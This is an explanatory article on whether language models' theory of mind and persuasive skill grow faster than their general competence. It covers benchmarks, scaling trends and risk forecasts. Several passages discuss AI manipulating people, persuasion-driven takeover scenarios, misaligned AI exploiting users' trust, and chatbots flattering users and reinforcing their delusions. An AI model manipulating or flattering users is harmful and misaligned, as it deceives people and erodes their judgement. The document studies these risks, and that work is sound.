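# Does skill at modeling human minds outpace general competence as AI models scale?

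## What it means for one skill to outpace another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve at different skills at different speeds. It is an open question whether they get better at understanding, predicting and influencing people faster, or earlier, than they get better at reasoning, coding and doing long tasks without supervision.

The order in which these skills develop matters for safety. If a model became good at persuasion well before it became good at most other work, its scores in mathematics and programming would look ordinary, and a developer who judged danger by those scores would have no reason to look closer. Kokotajlo's (2020) essay *Persuasion Tools* discussed an early version of this worry. Its subtitle raises the prospect of an "AI takeover without AGI or agency", meaning one that needs neither a machine of general human-level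 ability nor a machine that pursues goals. Kokotajlo's own forecast was mild: slow progress in persuasion tools, better defences against them, and some damage to people's shared ability to tell true from false. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has forecast superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. If general ability develops first instead, developers would see the first warning in general tests, and monitoring persuasion separately from early on would be less useful.

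### Three social skills

Being "good with people" covers at least three skills. The first is theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The second is predicting people, which is broader because a forecast of what a voter or customer will do can rest on habit and statistics alone. It is closely related to user modeling, which means inferring a particular person's traits, knowledge, goals or mood from their writing. The third is persuasion, which means changing someone's belief or behaviour through communication, whether by fair or unfair means.

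One person may be able to explain someone's behaviour, another to predict it, and a third to change it. Suppose a man of seventy has chest pain and won't see a doctor. His daughter can explain why: he thinks the pain comes from digging the garden, and he dreads hospitals because his brother died in one. But she can't persuade him to go. His wife can't explain his refusal, but after forty years with him she correctly predicts that he will agree to an appointment and cancel it the evening before. A neighbour who has never heard of the brother and wouldn't have predicted the cancellation finally gets him there by turning up with the engine running and telling him to get in.

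*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable split in a machine. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by disclosing some facts and withholding others. The persuader wins by disclosing two particular facts, but disclosing everything leads the target to choose a different proposal. In the harder condition, the persuader cannot see what the target knows or values and has to ask. This requires planning theory of mind, which means finding out what another person knows and wants, and choosing what to say to change what they do.

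The first target was a bot programmed to change its choice only when new information gave it reason to. When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 won 6% of games and human persuaders won 29%. When they were shown, o3 won 65% and humans won 22%. The researchers then replaced the bot with people acting out assigned values. In the hidden condition, o3 won 51% of 43 games and human persuaders won 34% of 44. Those samples are too small to settle who persuades better, but o3 won far more often than it had against the bot in the same condition. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without planning theory of mind. This conclusion is uncertain, because human targets may have volunteered information that the bot did not, and o3's poor result against the bot could also reflect weak multi-step planning or trouble with an unhelpful partner.

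A model can also predict what someone will do and fail to act on the prediction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, uses an example from rock-paper-scissors. A person who notices that an opponent always plays rock will play paper, but a language model may correctly predict rock and then play scissors.

A persuasion score counts how many people changed their minds, but it doesn't show whether they were manipulated or rationally persuaded. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that leave people able to endorse their new beliefs. The report notes that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

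### Tests and models

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which asks where someone will look for an object that another person moved while they were away. In the version that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother then moves it to the green one. To answer that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, a child has to set aside where they know the chocolate is and consider where Maxi believes it is. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that none of the 3- to 4-year-olds answered correctly, while 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did. But as Moore and colleagues point out, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them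 also gives the right answer, without any thought of beliefs.

Scale means either the size of a model, measured by its number of adjustable internal values (called parameters), or the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers usually compare models in tenfold steps because the same amount of extra computation makes less difference to a large model than to a small one. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a tenfold step takes roughly seventeen months.

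In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of text and other data, which produces a base model. Post-training then develops the base model further, for instance through instruction tuning on examples of good answers, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that a computer can verify. Reasoning models are post-trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and the gains from this have been clearest in mathematics, coding and science. Because post-training varies, two models of equal scale can differ widely in what they can do.

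In an agentic task, a model takes many steps with tools to reach a goal. It might search a program for a bug, edit the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent by this loop of acting, observing the effects and adjusting.

Most models have a jagged profile, meaning they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports that the phrase "jagged intelligence" is attributed to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Some writers use "jagged" for unevenness between similar questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concerns local failures that are hard to predict, in which a model answers one question correctly, then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Both kinds of unevenness matter here because a model may be strong at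 social tasks overall and still fail when the wording changes slightly.

Researchers disagree about how social skill compares with models' other abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, estimated the abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI. Social cognition was among the strongest, along with language and factual memory, while planning was among the weakest. But *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists understanding people's minds and feelings among the things that are difficult for current models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as social skill. The Prunty battery consists mostly of written questions, which suit a language model and leave out much of what happens when two people interact.

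### Three meanings of "outpace"

The claim that social skill outpaces general competence can mean at least three things. General competence here means performance across reasoning, knowledge, coding and agentic tasks, which researchers often combine into a single index.

If outpacing means growing faster, one skill outpaces another when it improves more per tenfold increase in scale, or per year. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in training computation. If training computation grows fivefold a year, that is about 1.3 points a year from computation alone. The two rates can differ, because a skill that developers improve mainly through post-training can improve quickly from year to year but hardly change with scale.

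One skill arrives earlier than another if it reaches a human reference level sooner. The reference is first an average person and later an expert. A skill can arrive early because it started high, even if it grows slowly.

A surplus is a score higher than a model's general competence predicts. This prediction is possible because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a statistical study of benchmark scores for frontier models, a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.82 between eight benchmarks. After removing the common factor, it also finds separate clusters for reasoning and execution, so a particular skill could still exceed the general level. The tests in those clusters cover mathematics, science and code, so they don't show whether social skill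 would form its own cluster.

An invented example shows how the readings can diverge. A family has four models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before. One test measures the share of listeners a model persuades, and the other measures the share of programming problems it solves.

| | Persuasion | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 40 | 10 |
| 10 times the computation | 46 | 25 |
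| 100 times | 52 | 40 |
| 1,000 times | 58 | 55 |
| Average human (any adult; working programmer) | 45 | 50 |
| Human expert | 73 | 70 |

Coding grows faster, by 15 points per step compared with 6 for persuasion. But persuasion reaches the average human level earlier, with the second model passing the human average of 45, while only the fourth model passes the human average of 50 in coding. Suppose that other models with the same general index as the fourth average 58 in persuasion and 55 in coding. Then the fourth model has no surplus in either skill. So whether coding, persuasion or neither outpaces the other in this table depends on which measure is used.

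Which skill reaches human level first can depend on whether the comparison is with ordinary people or experts. If the straight lines continue, coding reaches expert level at 10,000 times the smallest model's computation, and persuasion at about 300,000 times. A model family could therefore pass ordinary people in persuasion before coding, but pass experts in coding first.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to make both growth and surplus precise. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

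score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. On this scale the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, close to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The surplus is the actual score minus the score from the formula. Anthropic's Claude models tended to have a surplus on a coding benchmark and a deficit on one that mixes text and images.

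This way of measuring a surplus can show that certain models, or the newest ones, have a surplus in a social skill, but not that all models do. The fit adjusts each benchmark's difficulty so that the formula matches the scores as closely as possible, which makes surpluses and deficits on that benchmark roughly cancel out across the models. Showing that all models have a surplus requires an outside comparison, such as whether a model persuades better than a person with the same science and programming scores.

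### Why percentages on different tests do not compare

Evidence on this question usually comes as percentage scores, which are hard to compare when the tests differ in difficulty. If a model gets 90% on a test of social reasoning and 60% on a test of coding, it may be better at social reasoning, or the social reasoning test may just be easier. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of attempts is of little use without knowing how high the bar was.

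In Prunty and colleagues' data, the six models' average accuracy was 59.0% on questions that draw on factual memory and 57.3% on questions that draw on planning. These averages could hardly differ much, because almost every question in the battery draws on both abilities. A statistical model that also accounted for how heavily each question taxes each ability gave estimates of 5.59 for factual memory and 1.99 for planning, on a logarithmic scale. Social cognition had the highest raw accuracy of all, 65.2%, but its estimated level was 4.08, well below factual memory. Comparing abilities is still a problem with these estimates, because they rest on rubrics that grade each question's demands from 0 to 5, and Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a 4 for theory of mind is as hard as a 4 for working memory.

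Floors and ceilings especially distort growth rates. In Ho and colleagues' formula, with α set to 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score from 5% to 12% if the test is hard for the model, from 38% to 62% if the difficulty is about right, and from 95% to 98% if the test is easy. A social test that models have nearly mastered will therefore show slower growth than a coding test in mid-range, even if the underlying skills are improving equally fast. Faulty questions can also lower the ceiling below 100%. One partial remedy is to convert percentages into log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) before comparing benchmarks.

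Guessing raises scores by different amounts on different tests. Random choice earns 25% on a test with four options and 50% on a false-belief task with two possible locations. A score of 60% is therefore nearly half the distance from chance to perfection on the four-option test, but only a fifth of it on the false-belief task. Persuasion experiments have no known range from chance to perfection. They usually measure the average shift in agreement relative to a control group, in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale. A shift of 10 points may be a large success, though 10% would be a failing score on an exam. No one knows what the largest possible shift would be, and a listener who already agrees at 90 can move up by 10 at most.

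The choice of human reference group can by itself determine which skill arrives first. In the invented table, the coding standard was a working programmer. Most adults cannot program and would score near zero, so if the standard were adults in general, even the smallest model would already pass it and coding would arrive before persuasion. The choice also matters in real tests. Adults answered 83% of false-belief questions correctly in the written test that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used, so a model at 75% would be ahead of Wimmer and Perner's 4- to 6-year-olds and behind the adults. Experts at such a task are harder to identify than experts at persuasion, who might include salespeople, campaigners and negotiators. But the human persuaders in the study by Moore and colleagues were ordinary participants from an online recruitment platform, so beating them means reaching the average person's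 level at most.

Leaked questions can also distort the comparison. If a model's training text included a test, a high score may reflect memory. Van Duijn and colleagues note that stories like Maxi's, with the correct answers, are all over the internet and probably in most training collections. Other tests can leak too, but classic psychological tests are old, short and much discussed, unlike a fresh set of programming problems, so a careless comparison is likely to be biased in favour of social skill. Researchers can check for leaks when a developer publishes the training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data behind two generations of the open model OLMo and found none of their 12 scenarios there. Outsiders can't do this for most leading models, whose training data are secret, so newly written questions are the main safeguard.

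## Arguments that social skill should arrive early or late

### Altman's forecast

The best-known forecast that persuasion will come first is Altman's post on X from October 25, 2023. He expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion long before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and said this might lead to "very strange outcomes". He gave no reasons in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces.

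Whether the prediction of superhuman AI persuasion comes true depends on what counts as superhuman. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch sorts persuaders into tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own trade, and the best people alive, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk. Superhuman means clearly better than the best people on several dimensions, but not anything like hypnosis. AI has not yet met this standard, but it has met the laxer one of beating skilled people in an experiment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found this for text conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

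Altman's later statements describe a different worry. The Washington Times (2025) reported that at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, he listed three "scary categories" of AI risk. The first two were a bad actor using AI and a rogue AI. In the third, people come to rely on systems they can't understand, and society drifts in a strange direction without anyone acting out of malice. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that models might "accidentally take over the world". He said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it may subtly convince people of something nobody intended. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

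This second worry depends on how many people talk to one system, so it could come true even if the 2023 forecast fails. The two are easy to confuse. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), judged that 2025 had proved the forecast right, and pointed to chatbots that had reinforced the delusions of vulnerable users. But it explained this by saying that the chatbots were always available and almost always agreed, and a chatbot like that can do great harm without unusual skill at persuasion.

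### Why it might arrive early

One argument starts from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes this as learning patterns in how people use language. Those patterns depend on what the writers know and want. Suppose a story mentions that the airline has cancelled Anna's flight and that her brother hasn't heard. He texts her "Have a good", and the next word is "flight". A model that keeps track of what the brother knows might give that word a probability of 60%, while one that doesn't might give it 10%. Training penalises a model by −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next word, so the penalty is 0.7 bits for the first model and 3.3 for the second. Across a huge collection of letters, novels and arguments, training favours internal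 mechanisms that keep track of people's beliefs.

If this is right, theory of mind and user modeling should be good from the start and should improve with scale, since larger models predict text better. But they need not improve faster than other skills, because the training text also contains proofs and computer programs, and learning to predict those improves mathematics and coding in the same way. Predicting what a writer will say is also a different skill from persuading a reader. A model that learns to continue sales letters learns from all of them, including the ones that didn't persuade anyone. Pre-training is therefore a reason to expect models to reach average human persuasiveness early, but it gives little reason to expect them to surpass experts.

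Post-training adds a more direct reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. A second model learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(rater prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' formula. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Since the score tracks what raters like, an answer can gain as much from seeming right as from being right. Jones and Bergen write that developers have deliberately trained recent models to "elicit specific psychological reactions". On this argument social skill should jump with post-training and need not follow scale. Chat models should then have a surplus in persuasion over equally competent models that had less training of this kind.

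But a model can please people without persuading them. The easiest way to please a rater who wants lower taxes is to agree, which changes nobody's mind. Linch nevertheless counts such flattery as persuasion, because training has selected a disposition that influences people even if the model isn't pursuing a strategy in the conversation. That seems fair for beliefs people already hold, which flattery can strengthen, but it gives little reason to expect skill at changing the minds of people who disagree. Developers could also train models specifically to persuade, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined how much this helps, in experiments with 76,977 participants.

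Persuasive skill may also arrive before agentic skill because a persuasive conversation can be short. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result. It will complete a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. A ten-minute conversation has few steps and needs no tools, and a clumsy sentence usually doesn't ruin it. A model too unreliable to run a project alone could therefore already argue well.

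This argument is convincing for a single chat on a single topic. It is much weaker for persuasion in Linch's broad sense, which includes sustaining relationships, building a movement, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). A con artist who keeps up a false identity for months is doing a long task, and one contradiction can end it. The simple multiplication also makes agentic work look harder than it is, because a coding agent that breaks a program can often run the tests, see the error and try again.

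Social skill might also arrive early because models could get so much practice. A salesperson who talks to 20 customers a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years will have 200,000 conversations. ChatGPT had a few hundred million a day in 2025, according to *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay from the AI Futures Project by forecasters who expect very fast progress. At 300 million, that is 1,500 sales careers every day. The forecasters ask how efficient a model's learning would have to become for it to get something useful from so many conversations.

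The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that new knowledge about society often requires experiments on people, and that societies won't let AI developers scale those up quickly. They point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast developers could expand testing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks current systems learn slowly because they use data poorly, and that this could change.

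If practice matters this much, persuasion should improve from year to year as usage grows, even with training computation held constant, and the most popular chatbots should be more persuasive than their general competence would predict. But transcripts rarely show whether the user was persuaded. If someone asks about two pension funds, thanks the chatbot and leaves, the log doesn't show which fund they chose. Some users do write that an answer convinced them, but they are a small and unusual group. Conversations also don't improve a model unless a developer turns them into training data.

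A model that predicts people well could use that skill to make up for missing data on how real attempts at persuasion turn out. It could test a thousand pitches on a simulated listener and use the one that works best, which would turn skill at prediction into skill at persuasion. But the search would also find pitches that succeed because of mistakes in the simulation, and these may fail on the real person.

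### Why it might arrive late

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the ones that scored well. This works best when scoring is quick and accurate. A computer can run a program's tests or check a proof automatically, thousands of times. Testing an attempt at persuasion takes a human listener several minutes, and the result is noisy because some listeners would have changed their minds anyway and others only say they did, to be polite.

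A rough calculation shows how much noise there is. Suppose one pitch persuades 50% of listeners and another 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs this many listeners for each pitch:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

Training doesn't have to settle each comparison so firmly, because it averages over many, but the comparisons it learns from are just as noisy. Researchers also struggle with measurement. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch judges that people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

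This argument is mainly about how fast skills improve. If it is right, models should improve more each year at mathematics and coding than at persuasion. Reasoning models, which get much of their training on checkable problems, should also be less persuasive than their general competence would suggest.

Some people who take superhuman persuasion seriously still expect technical skill to matter first. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, AI 2027, weakly predicts that superhuman persuasion is possible. But it expects hacking to be among the first AI skills that matter in world politics, partly because AI is improving especially quickly at coding. Linch wrote most of the 2026 article on superhuman persuasion before METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its November assessment of how AI is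 accelerating research at Anthropic. After that report and several others, Linch added a note that superhuman persuasion now seemed somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research. This modest revision goes against the order Altman expected, though Linch still ranks persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about.

The gap could close in two ways. First, skill learned on checkable problems may carry over to persuasion, since a model that gets better at planning a proof may also get better at planning an argument. Persuasion would then still lag, but it wouldn't keep falling further behind. Second, some persuasion is itself checkable. A computer can record a completed purchase, so a company that trained a model on sales would have an automatic score, though a slower and noisier one than a programming test. The argument for late arrival therefore depends partly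 on what companies choose to train for.

Another argument for late arrival is that evolution probably made people better at persuasion than at mathematics. People have talked each other into alliances, marriages and feuds for as long as there has been language, and those who did it well or were hard to fool probably left more descendants. Nothing comparable selected people for algebra or programming, so AI should surpass people in mathematics before it does in persuasion. This doesn't imply that AI is improving more slowly at persuasion, since it could be improving just as fast and still have further to go.

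*Risks from AI persuasion* draws a narrower conclusion from evolution, that short interactions with untrusted parties shouldn't easily persuade people to change their actions in important ways. That conclusion doesn't cover an assistant someone has used every day for a year, because the interaction is long and the user has come to trust it. The essay also observes that persuasion today lacks personalised interaction time, and that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more.

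*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a very capable AI would be unlike a salesman because people would have good reason to believe it. The main question would be whether they notice when it tells them something wrong. Resistance to persuasion that evolved against strangers with something to gain may not help much with a source that has nearly always been right.

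Evolution also doesn't imply that the best human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares Clinton with the sprinter Usain Bolt. If humans had a hard limit of 15 miles per hour, many athletes would bunch together at that speed. Bolt instead stands almost alone at the far end of a bell curve, which suggests that the top human speed depends on how many humans there are, and that faster running is physically possible. By the same reasoning, it would be a strange coincidence if Clinton had the most charisma possible. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the level of the best humans, but it doesn't show how soon a model could surpass them. It also assumes that Clinton's success reflects skill, when successful politicians may owe much to being the right person at the right moment.

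Narayanan and Kapoor argue for a ceiling on other grounds. They say human affairs are partly random, so no amount of intelligence can remove all the error in predicting them. Suppose that, with the information a campaign can gather, the best possible forecast of which individuals will vote is right 70% of the time, and a veteran organiser is right 67% of the time. A vastly more intelligent forecaster with the same information could gain at most three points. Chess, by contrast, has no randomness and rewards fast calculation, so machines could go far beyond people.

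Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, AI's persuasive skill should level off near expert level and fall behind its general competence as that keeps rising. AI could still become more persuasive than most people early on, before its progress stalls, because it would not have to improve much to get there.

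An experiment can test the prediction about persuasion only if it asks people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor object that in earlier tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. AI has beaten experts in conversation, which counts against the broader idea that trained humans are near the limit of persuasion. But the narrower prediction stands until AI is better than trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest.

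The limit on accuracy also depends on the information available. In the voting example, 70% was the best possible accuracy for someone who knew what the campaign knew. An assistant that has read a voter's messages for a year has more information, so its limit is higher. The AI Futures Project makes the related point that if there is a limit to how much a mind can learn from a given amount of data, there is no reason to expect it to be at the human level.

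### Whether slightly superhuman would be enough

If a small advantage in persuasion is enough for large effects, it matters less how far AI can exceed human skill. Suppose the best human campaigner wins the votes of 3 in every 100 undecided people they talk to, and a model wins 4. The campaigner has time for 5,000 conversations before the election and wins 150 votes, while the model has 5 million conversations and wins 200,000. The model would still have won 150,000 with only the campaigner's skill, so most of its effect comes from reach. For this reason, *Risks from AI persuasion* predicts that AI could greatly influence opinion without superhuman skill if people spend a lot of time with it.

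*My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that superhuman persuasion may be only another step or two along a line that runs from the coolest child in a group of school friends, through a really good salesman, to Steve Jobs. It warns against picturing such persuasion as the power to hypnotise everyone instantly and then dismissing it as impossible. A single model used everywhere would also push everyone in the same direction, while the efforts of thousands of human campaigners partly cancel out.

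Sceptics reply that societies adapt. People who feel pushed become suspicious on their own, whereas a software flaw remains until someone fixes it. Rival campaigns would use their own models, and readers would learn to recognise the style and discount it. Kokotajlo's forecast of better defences against persuasion tools supports this argument. Governments have also begun to respond. The Decoder reports that New York and California were the first American states to regulate AI companions specifically. New York requires these apps to detect signs of self-harm and to keep reminding users that they are talking to an AI, with fines of up to $15,000 a day. Draft rules in China would require providers to step in when users show signs of addiction.

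All of these defences depend on someone noticing a problem. The new rules came after widely reported deaths and lawsuits. But a slow drift in what millions of people believe, which Altman worried about in 2025, might never produce a case to report. The influence of competing models would cancel out only if they pushed people in different directions, and models with similar training may share a bias.

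People also need time to adapt to persuasive AI, and they could have less of it if the skill arrives late. If AI became slightly better than the best human persuaders years before it could do research by itself, voters, courts and companies would have those years to learn from the first AI persuasion campaigns. If persuasion came later, it could arrive alongside automated AI research and then improve faster than laws or habits change.

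## Belief-reasoning tests across model sizes

To learn how scale affects a skill, researchers need models that differ mainly in size. Commercial developers rarely publish the size of their models or how much text they trained them on. They also withdraw old models, which prevents researchers from repeating experiments on them. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many come in families, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, whose members share most of their training method but range from about a billion parameters to 70 billion or more.

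A few developers also publish the training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked OLMo's data for leaked test questions and found one possible leak. Common Crawl, a web archive that feeds into that data, had seven entries for the site that hosts the stories, but the crawler had saved only the pages without the stories.

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that successive GPT models from OpenAI solved 40%, 70%, 90% and 95% of a set of false-belief tasks. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then showed that GPT-3.5 failed such tasks after small changes. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Even when the bag was transparent, the model gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it is full of chocolate.

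Ullman and Kosinski disagreed about how much such failures should count. Ullman imagined a machine that gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261, which suggests that it memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that eight altered stories, based on two of the 40 tasks, can't show how often a model fails. But his revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, made the test harder by also requiring models to pass true-belief controls, in which the character knows the facts. With these controls and some rewording, the best GPT-3.5 model's score fell from 90% to 20%, and GPT-4's from 95% to 75%.

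### Forty-one models on the same passages

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides the most useful set of passages for comparing models. It uses 12 stories in which one character puts something away and another moves it. Each story has 16 versions, for 192 passages in total. The versions vary whether the first character sees the move, whether the last sentence mentions what that character thinks or only what they do, and which location the text mentions first and last. Simple rules such as "name the last place mentioned" therefore score only 50%.

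Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave these passages to 41 open-weight models from five families. Each passage stops just before the location, and the researchers read off how probable the model finds each of the two places as the next word. They then calculated

log-odds = log p(original place) − log p(new place).

If a model assigns a 30% probability to the original place and 10% to the new one, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1. Positive log-odds count as choosing the original place, which is correct if the character missed the move and wrong if they saw it. The measure also detects shifts too small to change the answer. If a model's log-odds fall from 2 to 1 when the character sees the move, the model is responding to what the character knows.

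In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log-odds shifted in the right direction by more than chance would explain. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, reached 74.5%, while people had scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points (±4) with each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text had a clear independent effect.

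The same researchers also tested seven larger models, including versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters and Qwen with 72 billion, and the best of these scored 73.4%, no better than the 13-billion model. A gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in size suggests that one more such increase would bring the best model to the human level, but that projection starts from the 13-billion model, which was well above the trend. The trend may also understate how quickly the skill grows once a model has any of it, because many of the 41 models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

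The human figure of 82.7% also depends on whose answers are counted. In the 2022 study, 1,156 people were paid to read one passage each, but only 613 people's answers were kept, mostly because the others failed questions about where the object was at the start and end. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below the best open models. Trott and colleagues consider 82.7% the better estimate because three quarters of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither place, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention. That seems right for a comparison with attentive readers, but the filter also removed people who had read the story and misunderstood it, while the models' scores include every passage.

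The completion format could have put chat models at a disadvantage, since their developers train them to answer questions. When the researchers rephrased the passages as questions, the average for the 21 instruction-tuned models rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the top models didn't improve.

### One story in four versions

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models and scored the true-belief and false-belief halves separately. Larger models were more accurate on false-belief passages but less accurate on true-belief passages.

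One of the stories shows how this can happen. David and Marta bring home wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. Marta later moves it to the fridge to chill it. In the false-belief version, David is out buying snacks when she does this. In the true-belief version, he watches her and goes out afterwards. He comes back and wants the wine, and the passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The table gives the accuracy of four OLMo 2 models at the end of pre-training, averaged over all 12 stories. The column headings are parameter counts in billions.

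| Version | Right answer | 1 | 7 | 13 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David was out, "goes to get" | garage | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| David was out, "thinks" | garage | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| David watched, "goes to get" | fridge | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| David watched, "thinks" | fridge | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 13-billion model scores 94% on the second row, but in the fourth row, where David watched the move and the passage says "thinks", it still wrongly names the garage 81% of the time. It could get most of this pattern by following a crude rule of naming the place where the wine isn't whenever the passage says "thinks". That rule always gives the right answer when David was out and the wrong one when he watched.

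Because of this bias, a test without the true-belief passages would have made the skill seem to grow three times as fast. On the two false-belief rows, average accuracy rises from 27% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, or about 42 points per tenfold increase in parameters. On all four rows, it rises from 52% to 73%, or about 14 points per tenfold increase.

Some of the improvement is real, though. A model with a fixed preference for one place would name the garage equally often whether or not David saw the move, so the difference between the two cases shows how much his knowledge affects the answer. With "goes to get", the 7-billion model names the garage 4% of the time when he was out and never when he watched, a gap of 4 points. The gap is 44 points for the 13-billion model and 58 for the largest. With "thinks", the gaps are 25, 13 and 33 points, in the same order. Larger models'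 answers depend more on what David saw, but less reliably when the passage contains "thinks".

These numbers also depend on the method. The 13-billion-parameter model averages 64% in this table, but finished versions of it scored 74.5% on the same passages in the 41-model study. The two teams tested different stages of training and calculated word probabilities slightly differently. Whatever the cause, the ten-point difference is larger than the 8 points that Trott and colleagues associate with a tenfold increase in size.

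### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the bias to how people use "thinks". People usually say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when they don't know whether Bo went, or know that he didn't. If they were sure he had gone, they would say "Alex knows". In ordinary text, "thinks" therefore often signals a mistaken belief, and a model that has learned this will lean towards the wrong place whenever the word appears.

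People have the same bias. In the 2022 experiment, they named the original place more often after "thinks", and the effect was about as strong as in a typical one of the 41 models. But whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers far more than any model's. Trott and colleagues argue that language statistics alone could explain how people respond to the verb, but not how they respond to what a character knows.

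To test whether the verb causes the pattern, Kouwenhoven and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model pairs of passages that differed only in whether the last sentence said "thinks" or "goes to get". They subtracted one list from the other and combined the differences from 11 stories into a "think vector". Then they added this vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed the twelfth story.

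Adding the vector to a "goes to get" passage worked much like adding the word. Accuracy rose when the character had missed the move and fell when they had seen it. Subtracting the vector from a "thinks" passage had the opposite effect. However, adding the vector to false-belief passages that already said "thinks" lowered accuracy, which didn't fit the pattern. The researchers suggest that the score was already near its maximum and that adding the vector only disrupted the model. Overall, this is good evidence that the verb drives the answers, though only for one small model and two phrasings.

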